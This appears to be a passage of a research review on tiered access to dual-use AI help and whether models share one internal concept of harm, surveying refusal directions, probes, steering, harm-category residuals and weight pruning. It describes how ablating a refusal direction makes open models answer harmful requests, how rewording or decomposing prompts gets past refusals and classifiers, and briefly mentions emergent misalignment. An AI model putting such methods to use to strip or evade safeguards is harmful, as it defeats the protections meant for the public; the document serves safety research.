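# Tiered access to dual-use AI help, and whether a single internal concept of harm stands in its way

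## What verified-user tiers ask of a model, and why a single harm concept might matter

Dual-use help is assistance from an AI model that serves legitimate work but could also serve an attack. A user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to fix the code before anyone exploits it, or may have stolen it and want to break into the system that runs it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this request as an example of why restrictions against attackers also slow honest security work. OpenAI and Anthropic now respond with verified-user tiers, which give more permissive answers to people or organisations whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Such a tier works only if the company can grant some risky help and still withhold the rest. Some studies find that many kinds of harm share mechanisms inside language models, which might make that separation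 hard.

The wording of a request does not establish who sent it, because a defender and an attacker can use the same words and an attacker can easily add a cover story. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts given to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Both asked for the electrical details of igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that opened by asking how to light the material from afar. This is only one pair of prompts, but anyone who has been refused can rewrite a prompt in the more technical style. Models were also inconsistent across matched versions of a task in *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that keeps the task fixed while varying the apparent intent.

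### Access control as a general scheme

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the idea behind tiers. It starts with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies no longer recognise it. A system that has only the text to go on must treat the two alike. If it refuses both, it wrongly turns away the researcher, an error called over-refusal, and if it answers both, it helps the attacker. Wybitul links the second error to decomposition attacks, in which an attacker splits a plainly harmful question into ordinary-looking ones that each get through.

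The proposed remedy is to get the missing context from outside the conversation, using facts about the user that are hard to fake. The provider and experts in the field sort sensitive knowledge into content categories by subject and risk, then attach a form of verification to each. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. Whenever the model produces an answer, the system classifies the answer and checks whether the user has clearance for that category. If the user lacks clearance, the system refuses by default. If the classification is uncertain, the system may instead let the answer through with extra logging and review.

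Wybitul argues that the friction would be small. Identity checks cost under two dollars per user, and topics related to pathogens made up 0.85% of a sample of one million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, so even a crude system that required verification for all of them would affect few requests. That percentage comes from a keyword search over topic labels from consumer accounts, and an average over all users is a poor measure of the effect on biologists, who would bear the burden. Wybitul also concedes that certain harmful knowledge may break down only into pieces that harmless work also needs, that some countries lack the relevant certificates, and that a system linking names to requests creates a risk of surveillance. Wybitul proposes the design without testing it in an experiment.

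Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* similarly proposes setting the level of access by the risk of the tool and checking that users are legitimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that a developer could ask users for a statement of intended use and review it, much as research institutions review dual-use experiments. *Structured access* (2022) distinguishes two ways a developer could keep a model from making medical diagnoses. The developer can build the control into the software, for example by removing medical text from the training data, or control who reaches the model by vetting people. A verified-user tier needs both kinds of control, and the difficulty in all these proposals is that, after the vetting, something technical has to give different people different answers.

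### Refusal training and the inside of a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. After the first long round of training, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

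Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. According to Yuan and colleagues, the resulting model either complies fully or refuses outright. This works badly for dual-use requests, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one is not. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completions, which scores the answer instead of classifying the request. The reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is. The model can then take a middle course, such as giving general guidance without operational detail. But the method gives the model no information about who is asking, and a penetration tester (someone paid to attack a client's systems to find their weaknesses) may need exactly the operational detail that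 the model leaves out.

Much of the research on how refusal works inside a model treats the activations at one point in the computation as a position in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which a concept such as harmfulness appears to vary. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one by simple subtraction. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and took the difference:

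r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Arditi and colleagues then changed the activations x of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, while the models were running. In one test they added the direction, giving x + r. Adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes is called steering. In another they removed whatever part of the activations lies along the direction, giving x − (r̂ · x) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. These models are small by present standards, but the result is the main reason for thinking that refusal might depend on one internal signal.

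A researcher can also read activations without changing them, using a small classifier called a probe. The simplest kind, a baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and averages the sums over the tokens. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues warn against concluding too much from the presence of information alone.

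Interventions such as steering and pruning give stronger evidence. In pruning, researchers set chosen weights to zero and see which behaviour disappears. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare pruning to lesion studies in neuroscience. They note that it can show the removed weights were necessary for the behaviour, but not that they were sufficient, since a model with only those weights would not work at all.

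### Where a provider can enforce a tier

One option is for the provider to make its safety classifier less strict for verified users. This classifier is a separate system that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them, independently of the main model's own refusals. Wybitul considers this the most practical option, but notes that providers often keep such classifiers small for speed, and an attacker can exploit the gap in ability between the classifier and the model. A classifier that reads only text has its own weights, so how the main model represents harm does not affect it.

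Some classifiers, however, read the main model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines external classifiers with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected, and reports better robustness with less computation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that scores every token for signs of cyber misuse. With both set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and a second language model reading the text caught 72.7%. A probe can only use distinctions that the activations contain, so this sort of classifier depends on the model's own representation of harm. Relaxing any classifier leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so the model may still refuse a verified user who gets past the classifier.

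The provider can instead give the model a credential, a signal such as a special token or account setting that marks the user as authorised. The same weights must then answer when the credential is present and refuse when it is absent. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) built something similar in *Mark, Don't Erase*. During training they put a special token in front of hazardous sentences about biology, then fine-tuned the model to give the hazardous answer after the token and to refuse the same question without it. Only the provider's software can insert the token. They aimed to make refusals more precise for the public, who never receive the token, but a tier could in principle supply it for verified users. Wybitul accepts that a model could learn to use outside context, but expects the result to be more opaque and less modular than a classifier. The credential approach depends heavily on the model's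 representation of harm, because the credential has to unlock one set of requests without affecting the others.

The remaining option is a separately tuned version of the model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes one that the company trained mainly to be more permissive on security tasks. Here the dependence arises during training, because fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for everything else, even if all the examples concern security. Wybitul discusses a different approach, which gives ordinary users a model that lacks the restricted knowledge altogether. That model would be very hard to attack, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of versions. In practice companies mix methods. OpenAI's current tiers, Blue and Red, both reduce refusals on some ordinary models, and Red can also lead to access to specialised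 cyber models.

### The argument from one harm concept to failed tiers

In the argument below, which sets out the worry about tiers, a harm category is a subject area of harmful requests, such as malware, fraud or hate speech.

1. A model has one internal concept of harm, which covers every harm category.
2. Refusal follows that concept, so the model refuses a request because the request registers as harmful.
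3. Therefore a change that makes the model help with one kind of harmful request will also loosen its refusals of the rest.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises unless we also assume that a developer can get a model to comply only by weakening its concept of harm or that concept's connection to refusal. Premises 1 and 2 do not rule out other methods. A model that represents the subject of a request as well as its harmfulness could learn an exception. For instance, it could learn to refuse any request it represents as harmful unless the request concerns exploit testing and a credential is present.

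It is also possible that the single concept takes account of context. If the model does not treat an authorised test of the user's own server as harmful, it can help with the test without the provider having to loosen anything. In that case a single concept of harm would help tiered access, because it would already separate the requests the provider wants to allow from those it wants refused.

Still, the argument is stronger than its logical gap suggests. Training on examples of compliance favours whichever change to the weights produces compliance most easily, and lowering refusal in general may be easier than learning a narrow exception. Whether this happens has to be tested, and the result may depend on the model and the training data.

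### Four claims inside "one concept"

The first premise is also ambiguous. "One concept of harm" could mean that a model recognises all kinds of harm in the same way, that it refuses requests for them in the same way, that it produces harmful answers of all kinds in the same way, or that training on one kind changes its behaviour on the others. These claims need different evidence, and each can be true while the others are false.

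*Shared recognition* means that the same direction in the activations marks a request as harmful whether it concerns malware or hate speech. This alone does not rule out tiered access, because the activations may also show which category a request belongs to. Shared recognition matters most for probes, since a probe that detects only general harmfulness cannot be relaxed for one category without being relaxed for the others.

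*Shared refusal* means that a model declines through one mechanism, whatever the reason for declining. Experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggest that models work this way. They also show the danger, since removing a single direction disabled refusal on a mixed set of harmful requests. But recognising harm may be separate from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, steered models along two different directions and then asked them whether the request could cause harm. Steering along one direction led the models to call harmless requests harmful, while steering along the other tended to make them refuse without changing that judgement. If several separate judgements of harm feed one refusal mechanism, a developer might be able to adjust the judgement for one category without changing the mechanism.

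The third claim, *shared production*, is that a model uses the same weights to write different kinds of harmful answers once it has failed to refuse. Orgad and colleagues tested this directly and found substantial sharing across harm types. If exploits and hate speech rely on the same weights, a provider that deletes weights to remove the model's ability to write hate speech could also damage its ability to write exploits. A provider that leaves the abilities in place and controls only permission avoids this problem, but must rely entirely on refusals and classifiers, because a model that can write exploits for verified users also keeps the weights it would use for other harms.

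*Shared change under training* is the claim closest to the practical worry. It predicts spillover, where a change trained or edited into how a model handles one kind of request also appears in how it handles others. Spillover could occur even if the model represented each harm category separately, because fine-tuning might act on something the categories have in common. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were more alike across categories than harmfulness directions, and they suggest that training a model to accept one kind of harmful request may weaken a refusal signal that all the categories share. They did not test this explanation. Conversely, a model might share recognition, refusal and production across categories and still show little spillover if the developer included enough refusals from the other categories in the fine-tuning data.

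Some direct evidence indicates that the last two claims are separate. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated, harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce this effect, but pruning a different set did. Evidence that harmful answers rely on common weights is therefore not enough to establish what fine-tuning does.

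### Selectivity between and within harm categories

Tiers also require a model to be selective in two ways. Selectivity between categories means allowing one harm category while refusing the others, such as helping with exploits but not fraud. Selectivity within a category means allowing some of its requests while refusing others, such as helping with penetration testing but not ransomware. A tier for security work needs both, because approval as a security researcher doesn't entitle someone to help with pathogens, or with everything in cybersecurity. For example, OpenAI's approved defenders can get help analysing malware but not deploying it.

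Alfano and colleagues had to decide which security work counts as harmful when they built training data for their probe. They treat purely defensive work, such as developing patches, as always harmless, and purely offensive work, such as releasing a worm or stealing credentials, as always harmful. They count penetration testing and network scanning as harmful only when the purpose is malicious.

A model's ability to tell categories of harm apart is weak evidence that it can tell legitimate from harmful requests within a category. Malware and hate speech differ in vocabulary and subject, so a model could separate them by topic without any sense of which security work is legitimate. Separating by topic fails within a category because, as Lee and colleagues point out, hazardous and harmless knowledge in a dual-use field share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. When they plotted a model's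 activations for biology questions on two axes, 43% of ordinary virology exam questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous questions. A two-axis plot leaves out most of the information in the activations, so the two sets may be easier to separate in the full space.

Better separation in the activations would not be enough for the requests in the middle, though. A penetration test of the user's own server and an attack on a stranger's can involve the same commands and differ only in whether the server's owner has agreed.

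## Measurements of harm inside model activations

The case for a single internal signal began with research on refusal. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers that chat software adds after the user's instruction to open the model's turn. Each combination of layer and template token gave a candidate direction. They kept the one that stopped the most refusals when removed and caused the most when added, provided it changed little else. They also made the removal permanent by editing every matrix that writes into the model's activations so that the model could no longer write along that direction. After this edit, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. Llama 2 7B did so for 23% with its default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and 80% without it.

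The harmful instructions in this experiment came from four datasets that mix many kinds of harm, and subtracting one pooled average from another can give only one direction. So the models may also have had separate directions for refusing malware or fraud, but Arditi and colleagues did not look for them.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

It was also unclear whether the direction represented harm or only the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues noted that a chat model may stop refusing a prompt when the template tokens after it are removed, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token, just before the reply. At both positions, the model has already processed the whole request.

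At each position, the researchers first found the centre of the activations for two groups of requests: harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then checked which centre the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered were closer to the refused harmful requests, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to the answered harmless ones. At the last template token, the wrongly answered requests were instead closer to the answered group, and the wrongly refused ones to the refused group. The activations at the end of the instruction thus followed whether the request was harmful, and those just before the reply followed whether the model was about to refuse.

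The two positions gave different directions, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular). Adding either direction to a harmless request made models refuse, so the researchers could not distinguish them by refusals alone. They instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

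The cake example is ambiguous by itself, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word of refusal. The slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also give the opposite case, a request to make a bomb. The model ordinarily answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed its answer to "No". A direction that represented harm should have left the answer as "Certainly". The refusal direction seems instead to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever they mean in context.

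Later work on other models supports the separation. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) studied 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion weights. Some were copies that other people had edited to remove the refusal direction, using the weight edit described above. Llorente-Saguer scored the harm readings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The copies without refusal scored within 0.003 of the ordinary chat models, so the edit that disabled refusal barely affected the recognition of harm.

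*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested the separation on 15 models with up to 32 billion weights, using requests that one model refused and another answered. A harm score that depends only on the request cannot match both models' decisions, but a score that reflects each model's own decision can. The paper's statistic is 0 for a score that all models share. It was about 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply opens with a refusal, and for the harm reading it was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply.

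Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more by category than refusal directions do. An adjustment meant only for cybersecurity therefore has more category-specific information to use in the model's representation of a request's harmfulness than in the later refusal signal.

### How many directions refusal has

Refusal also involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step so that removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also penalised changes to the model's ordinary answers.

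They then looked for sets of such directions. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions, meaning up to five perpendicular directions that they could mix in any positive proportions and still control refusal. The larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models.

Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers combine what was separate in earlier ones. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers. They therefore required that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and found several directions that met this stricter condition. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together disabled refusal more effectively than removing the single direction found by subtracting averages.

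That is good evidence for several refusal mechanisms, but the experiment doesn't link any of them to a harm category. The search used the same mixed requests for every direction, so it wasn't set up to find one for malware and another for hate speech. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar structure in Llama 3 8B, where one dominant direction governs refusal and several smaller ones represent distinct features.

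In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether refusal differs by category. They computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 groups of prompts. Some groups were harmful, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others called for refusal for different reasons, such as an incomplete question or a request for something the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and those for the harmful groups were closer to one another than to the rest.

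Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Stronger steering made the model refuse more harmful requests and wrongly refuse more harmless ones, at about the same rate for every direction. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information. Removing the safety direction made refusals collapse across the harmful groups together, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of the prompts in the other groups.

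Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features were active across all kinds of refusal, and others only in particular kinds. So the model holds some category-specific information about refusal, but adding or removing a direction mostly affects the part that all categories share. A provider that tried to relax refusals for cybersecurity this way would probably relax them for hate speech too. Fine-tuning may have a different effect, because training can change a model in ways that adding a fixed direction cannot.

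### How much the harm categories overlap

If categories of harm are to be separated using the model's internal representation of harm, it matters how much they overlap there. Shah, Angeline and colleagues report the most extreme overlap in *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025). They trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each subcategory of harm in the CatQA dataset, such as racial hate, employment scams and data theft. Each probe learned to distinguish ten prompts on its subject from ten general instructions in Alpaca, a common set of harmless requests.

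A probe's learned weights form a vector, and the researchers asked how many directions they needed to reproduce all 55 vectors. Singular value decomposition answers this by finding the best set of perpendicular directions and giving each a value σ for how much of the vectors it accounts for. The effective rank K is the smallest number m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95.

K was 1 at every layer except one. On this measure, the model represents 55 kinds of harm along nearly a single line.

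A 95% threshold is less strict than it seems, though. Suppose the 55 vectors all had the same length and every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. The leading direction would then account for (1 + 54 × 0.95) / 55, or 95.1%, and K would be 1. Each vector would still have its own component outside that direction, with a little over a fifth of the vector's length. A component this small may be enough to distinguish malware from hate speech.

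Shah and colleagues found signs of such leftover information. After they removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes trained on what remained were still accurate. There are also reasons to doubt that the common line is harm. Each probe compared its subject with general instructions from another dataset, so any difference in style between the two datasets would appear in all 55 probes. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.65 on data from other sources. "Halifax" and "spokesman" were among the words that most strongly triggered the weapons probe at one layer and the data-theft probe at another.

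Maruyama and Pace used many more prompts and found more structure. They studied 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. For seven harm categories, they averaged the activations of 1,000 harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The seven resulting directions overlapped throughout training but never merged. Violence, drug offences, financial crime and other non-violent crime stayed close together, while privacy violations remained the furthest from the rest.

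Most of this arrangement formed early in the first round of training and then changed little. The largest single shift came when the developers began fine-tuning the model to follow instructions. This shift moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general harm direction, but the categories remained far from identical.

Maruyama and Pace also steered the finished model, which ordinarily refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Adding a harm direction raised refusals greatly, in some cases to nearly all questions, but subtracting it lowered them only modestly. Subtracting a harm direction for a verified user may therefore fail to unlock the help that the user was promised.

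### What remains after subtracting general harm

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assumed the overlap and studied what the parts that don't overlap do. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the 11 main categories of CatQA. Each category has five subcategories, which together make up the 55 subjects that the probes above covered.

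The researchers wrote harmful and harmless prompts in pairs that share a topic and sentence form. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless one replaces the cannabis with heirloom tomatoes. In a malware pair, the harmful prompt is a request for help coding a virus that deletes files, and the harmless one is a request for help coding a tool that backs them up. The researchers kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. For each model they built 12 sets of 100 pairs, one for each of 11 categories and one that drew evenly on all of them.

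At the last token of the instruction, they subtracted the average harmless activations from the average harmful ones. A category's set gave its harm vector v_c, and the pooled set gave the general harm vector v_g. They then subtracted the part of each category's vector that lies along the general one:

residual_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

Here v̂_g is v_g scaled to length one, and the dot product measures how far v_c extends in that direction. Subtracting that component from v_c leaves the category residual, which is perpendicular to the general harm vector by construction. The calculation was repeated at every layer.

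Park and colleagues tested the residuals by adding them to the activations of 100 harmless Alpaca instructions and asking the model whether each instruction could cause harm, using the "Certainly" or "No" question described above. They set every residual to the same length before adding it, so the results show what each residual can do at a given strength, but not how large it is in an ordinary request. Qwen also needed a higher strength than the other models (0.6 times the length of the general harm vector, compared with 0.25), so only the order of the categories is comparable between models.

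The order was very stable across the three models. In all of them, the residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence did most to make harmless instructions look harmful. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects. The table gives the rank correlation for each pair of models, which is 1 when both put the 11 categories in the same order.

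| Models compared | Order for "could this cause harm?" | Order for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The second column of correlations comes from a separate test, in which the researchers gave the model the harmless instructions directly and counted how many it now refused. These results varied more across models. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

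In Qwen, a residual's effect on harm judgements could also differ widely from its effect on refusals. The hate residual raised the share of instructions that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. The illegal-activity residual raised harmful judgements by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1% of instructions. With about a hundred prompts, those refusal rates amount to one refusal against seven, so they are less certain than the judgement figures. The overall results held on a second set of 100 instructions. Within each model, residuals that raised harm judgements more also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, so the Qwen contrast is an exception.

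Five categories had residuals with a weak effect on harm judgements or almost none: malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. Park and colleagues interpret such residuals as carrying mainly the subject of a category. On that reading, these models classify a malware request as harmful mostly through the signal that all categories share.

For a cyber tier, the residual could help a system recognise which requests a security credential should cover. But a provider that wanted the model to represent malware as less harmful would have to change the shared signal, which also marks hate speech and fraud.

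The malware result is suggestive at best, because the test added the residual to everyday instructions that mostly had nothing to do with code. A malware signal might have a stronger effect in a request that already concerns software. A cyber tier would also cover more than the malware category. CatQA puts ransomware and spyware under malware, but cybercrime under illegal activity, phishing under fraud, and data theft under privacy violations. The residuals for two of those other categories had a clearer effect.

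Park and colleagues also added residuals at one layer and measured how closely the activations at later layers aligned with the general harm vector. Most residuals increased that alignment more than random perpendicular directions did. The later layers evidently turned some of the category signal into general harm, which makes it harder to treat a residual as separate from general harm. Perpendicular refusal directions affected one another in a similar way in the experiments on cones.

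### A worked example with two categories

A small calculation shows how categories can share most of their harm signal and still be separable. The numbers are invented. Let g, r₁ and r₂ be perpendicular vectors of length one, with g standing for general harm, r₁ for what is particular to cybersecurity and r₂ for what is particular to biology. Suppose that a harmful request in each field produces these activations:

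cyber = 0.8g + 0.6r₁

biology = 0.8g + 0.6r₂

Both vectors have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The model refuses whenever the reading on g exceeds 0.5, so at first it refuses both requests.

Now suppose that a developer wants the model to help with cyber requests and removes the whole cyber vector from the activations. A cyber request then reads zero on g and the model answers it. But the biology request overlaps with the cyber vector by 0.64, so the edit subtracts 0.64 × cyber from it as well. Its reading on g becomes

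0.8 − 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.288

This is below 0.5, so the model now answers the biology request too. Nobody edited anything specific to biology, and the spillover came entirely through g.

If the developer removes only r₁, the cyber request still scores 0.8 on g and the model still refuses it. The weak malware residual suggests this situation, in which the category-specific part contributes little to the judgement of harm.

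A partial edit works better. Removing 40% of the cyber vector lowers the cyber request's reading on g to 0.48, so the model answers it, while the biology request falls only to about 0.595 and the model still refuses. Any share from 37.5% to just under 58.6% has this effect. So even a crude edit can avoid spillover when the overlap is large, although there is less room for error. A biology request that began at 0.6 on g instead of 0.8 could easily fall below the threshold.

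The remaining option is to leave the activations alone and change the refusal rule. The model then refuses when the reading on g exceeds 0.5, unless the user has a credential and the reading on r₁ also exceeds 0.5. A cyber request reads 0.6 on r₁, so the model answers it for a credentialed user. A biology request reads zero on r₁, so the model refuses it for everyone.

| Change | Cyber reading on g | Biology reading on g | Outcome |
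|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | Refuses both |
| Remove the whole cyber vector | 0 | 0.288 | Answers both |
| Remove 40% of the cyber vector | 0.48 | 0.595 | Answers cyber only |
| Remove r₁ alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | Refuses both |
| Exempt credentialed requests above 0.5 on r₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 | Answers cyber only, with a credential |

The rule works because it uses r₁ only to identify the subject, not to represent harm. It also combines two conditions, which adding or subtracting a fixed direction cannot do. A language model has the layers to compute such a rule, but experiments with actual credentials would have to show whether training produces one. Real activations are also messier than the example. If later layers turn part of r₁ into g, removing r₁ in an early layer could still lower the harm reading.

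The same rule fails within cybersecurity. Suppose a request for ransomware gives 0.8g + 0.6r₁ and a request for help with a penetration test gives 0.6g + 0.8r₁. Without a credential, the model refuses both requests because both exceed 0.5 on g. With one, it answers both because they also exceed 0.5 on r₁. The credential therefore gives the user access to everything in the subject area, including the ransomware.

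A stricter rule could exempt only requests with a g reading below 0.7, which would allow the penetration test and block the ransomware. This works only if the two requests produce different readings, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Mishra and colleagues cite 2026 work by Schwarz in which probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.69.

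### Wording and other confounds

A reading that appears to measure harm may respond to something simpler. Llorente-Saguer points out that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used dataset, all end in a full stop, while the Alpaca instructions usually do not, so punctuation alone separates the two almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the punctuation from every prompt before taking measurements. A study that skips this step can find a very accurate "harm direction" that partly detects punctuation.

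Maruyama and Pace found that their harm directions scored very high on AUROC even at the earliest Olmo checkpoint. The model was then near the start of training, with weights still close to random, and could not have learned what harm is. When they had a language model reword the test prompts, the scores at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so some other feature of the prompts must have distinguished the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

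Many of these studies measure harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, which adds another risk. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Li and colleagues that a difference between average activations at the instruction can reflect the instruction's particular wording.

The harm direction researchers find also depends on how they extract it. Llorente-Saguer computed harm directions from the same layer of the same models in two ways. One took the highest value of each activation across the tokens of the request, and the other used the last token before the reply. The two directions were 73 degrees apart, though both detected harm well. Part of that gap may reflect the difference between harmfulness and refusal, because the original refusal direction was also extracted at the last token before the reply. Even so, the angle between the directions for two categories means little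 unless researchers extracted both in the same way.

Researchers disagree about how much a harm reading adds to the words themselves. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from their harmfulness readings. It caught 75% of requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen 2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. Mishra and colleagues then tested the detector on over 2,000 reworded requests, and Llama Guard 3 did better in all 15 models. They also compared Latent Guard with a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a prompt. With the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless training examples, the word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.75 and Latent Guard reached 0.65.

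A linear probe trained on those examples did better, scoring 0.81, but a classifier using a general-purpose numerical summary of the text scored 0.79. The probe was clearly better only on harmful requests that included a legitimate-sounding argument. Such wording matters most for dual-use help, so the activations may hold some useful information there. The readings still missed a great deal. For example, none of them flagged a request that opened by stressing the importance of fraud prevention and led Gemma 3 12B to explain techniques for fabricating invoices. That request is labeled harmful in the dataset, but an auditor might send the same one.

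The matched pairs in the study of category residuals remove much of this problem. Both halves of a pair have similar wording, and often the same last word, so a full stop or a difference in style cannot explain the vectors. Steering adds evidence that the model uses the directions. But the pairs still differ in words such as "virus" and "infected". Park and colleagues also kept only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Harm and refusal therefore coincide perfectly in their data, and their analysis depends on the choice of token to separate the two.

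These models all have open weights, and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters. The largest, with 72 billion, was used in the original refusal experiments. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported refusal cones of higher dimension, so the geometry may keep changing with size. None of the experiments used the models behind OpenAI's or Anthropic's tiers. The categories also don't match what the tiers have to separate. CatQA includes tax planning and adult-themed humour but has no category for pathogens, so the biology vector in the worked example has no measured counterpart among the 11 residuals.

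## Experiments that remove the weights behind harmful answers

Research on activations mostly concerns how a model registers a harmful request and whether it then refuses. Orgad and colleagues studied how a model writes a harmful answer once refusal has failed. They pruned the weights needed to write such answers and measured what the model could no longer do. Their results are the strongest evidence that different kinds of harmful answer depend on the same parts of a model. Most of the experiments used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

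### How the method chooses weights

The researchers first needed harmful answers to analyse, so they disabled refusal in a copy of each model and had the copy answer 412 requests from AdvBench. They then estimated how much each weight had contributed to those answers. The estimate starts from the loss, which is low when the model considers an answer likely:

L = −log p(answer | request)

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight W increases. The importance score multiplies the two:

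I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −I(W). For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, and removing it raises the loss by about 0.1. The harmful answer becomes less likely, so the weight was helping to produce it. Removing a weight with a positive score would make the harmful answer more likely, so the method keeps those weights. The score is approximate because it assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate all the way to zero and treats each weight separately. It is fast to compute, since one forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores for every weight.

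A weight might score highly only because the model needs it to write anything at all. To protect such weights, Orgad and colleagues scored the model again on 412 ordinary Alpaca instructions and their answers, from which safety-related prompts had already gone. This time they ignored the sign of the score, because they wanted to keep any weight with a large influence in either direction. They then pruned the set difference:

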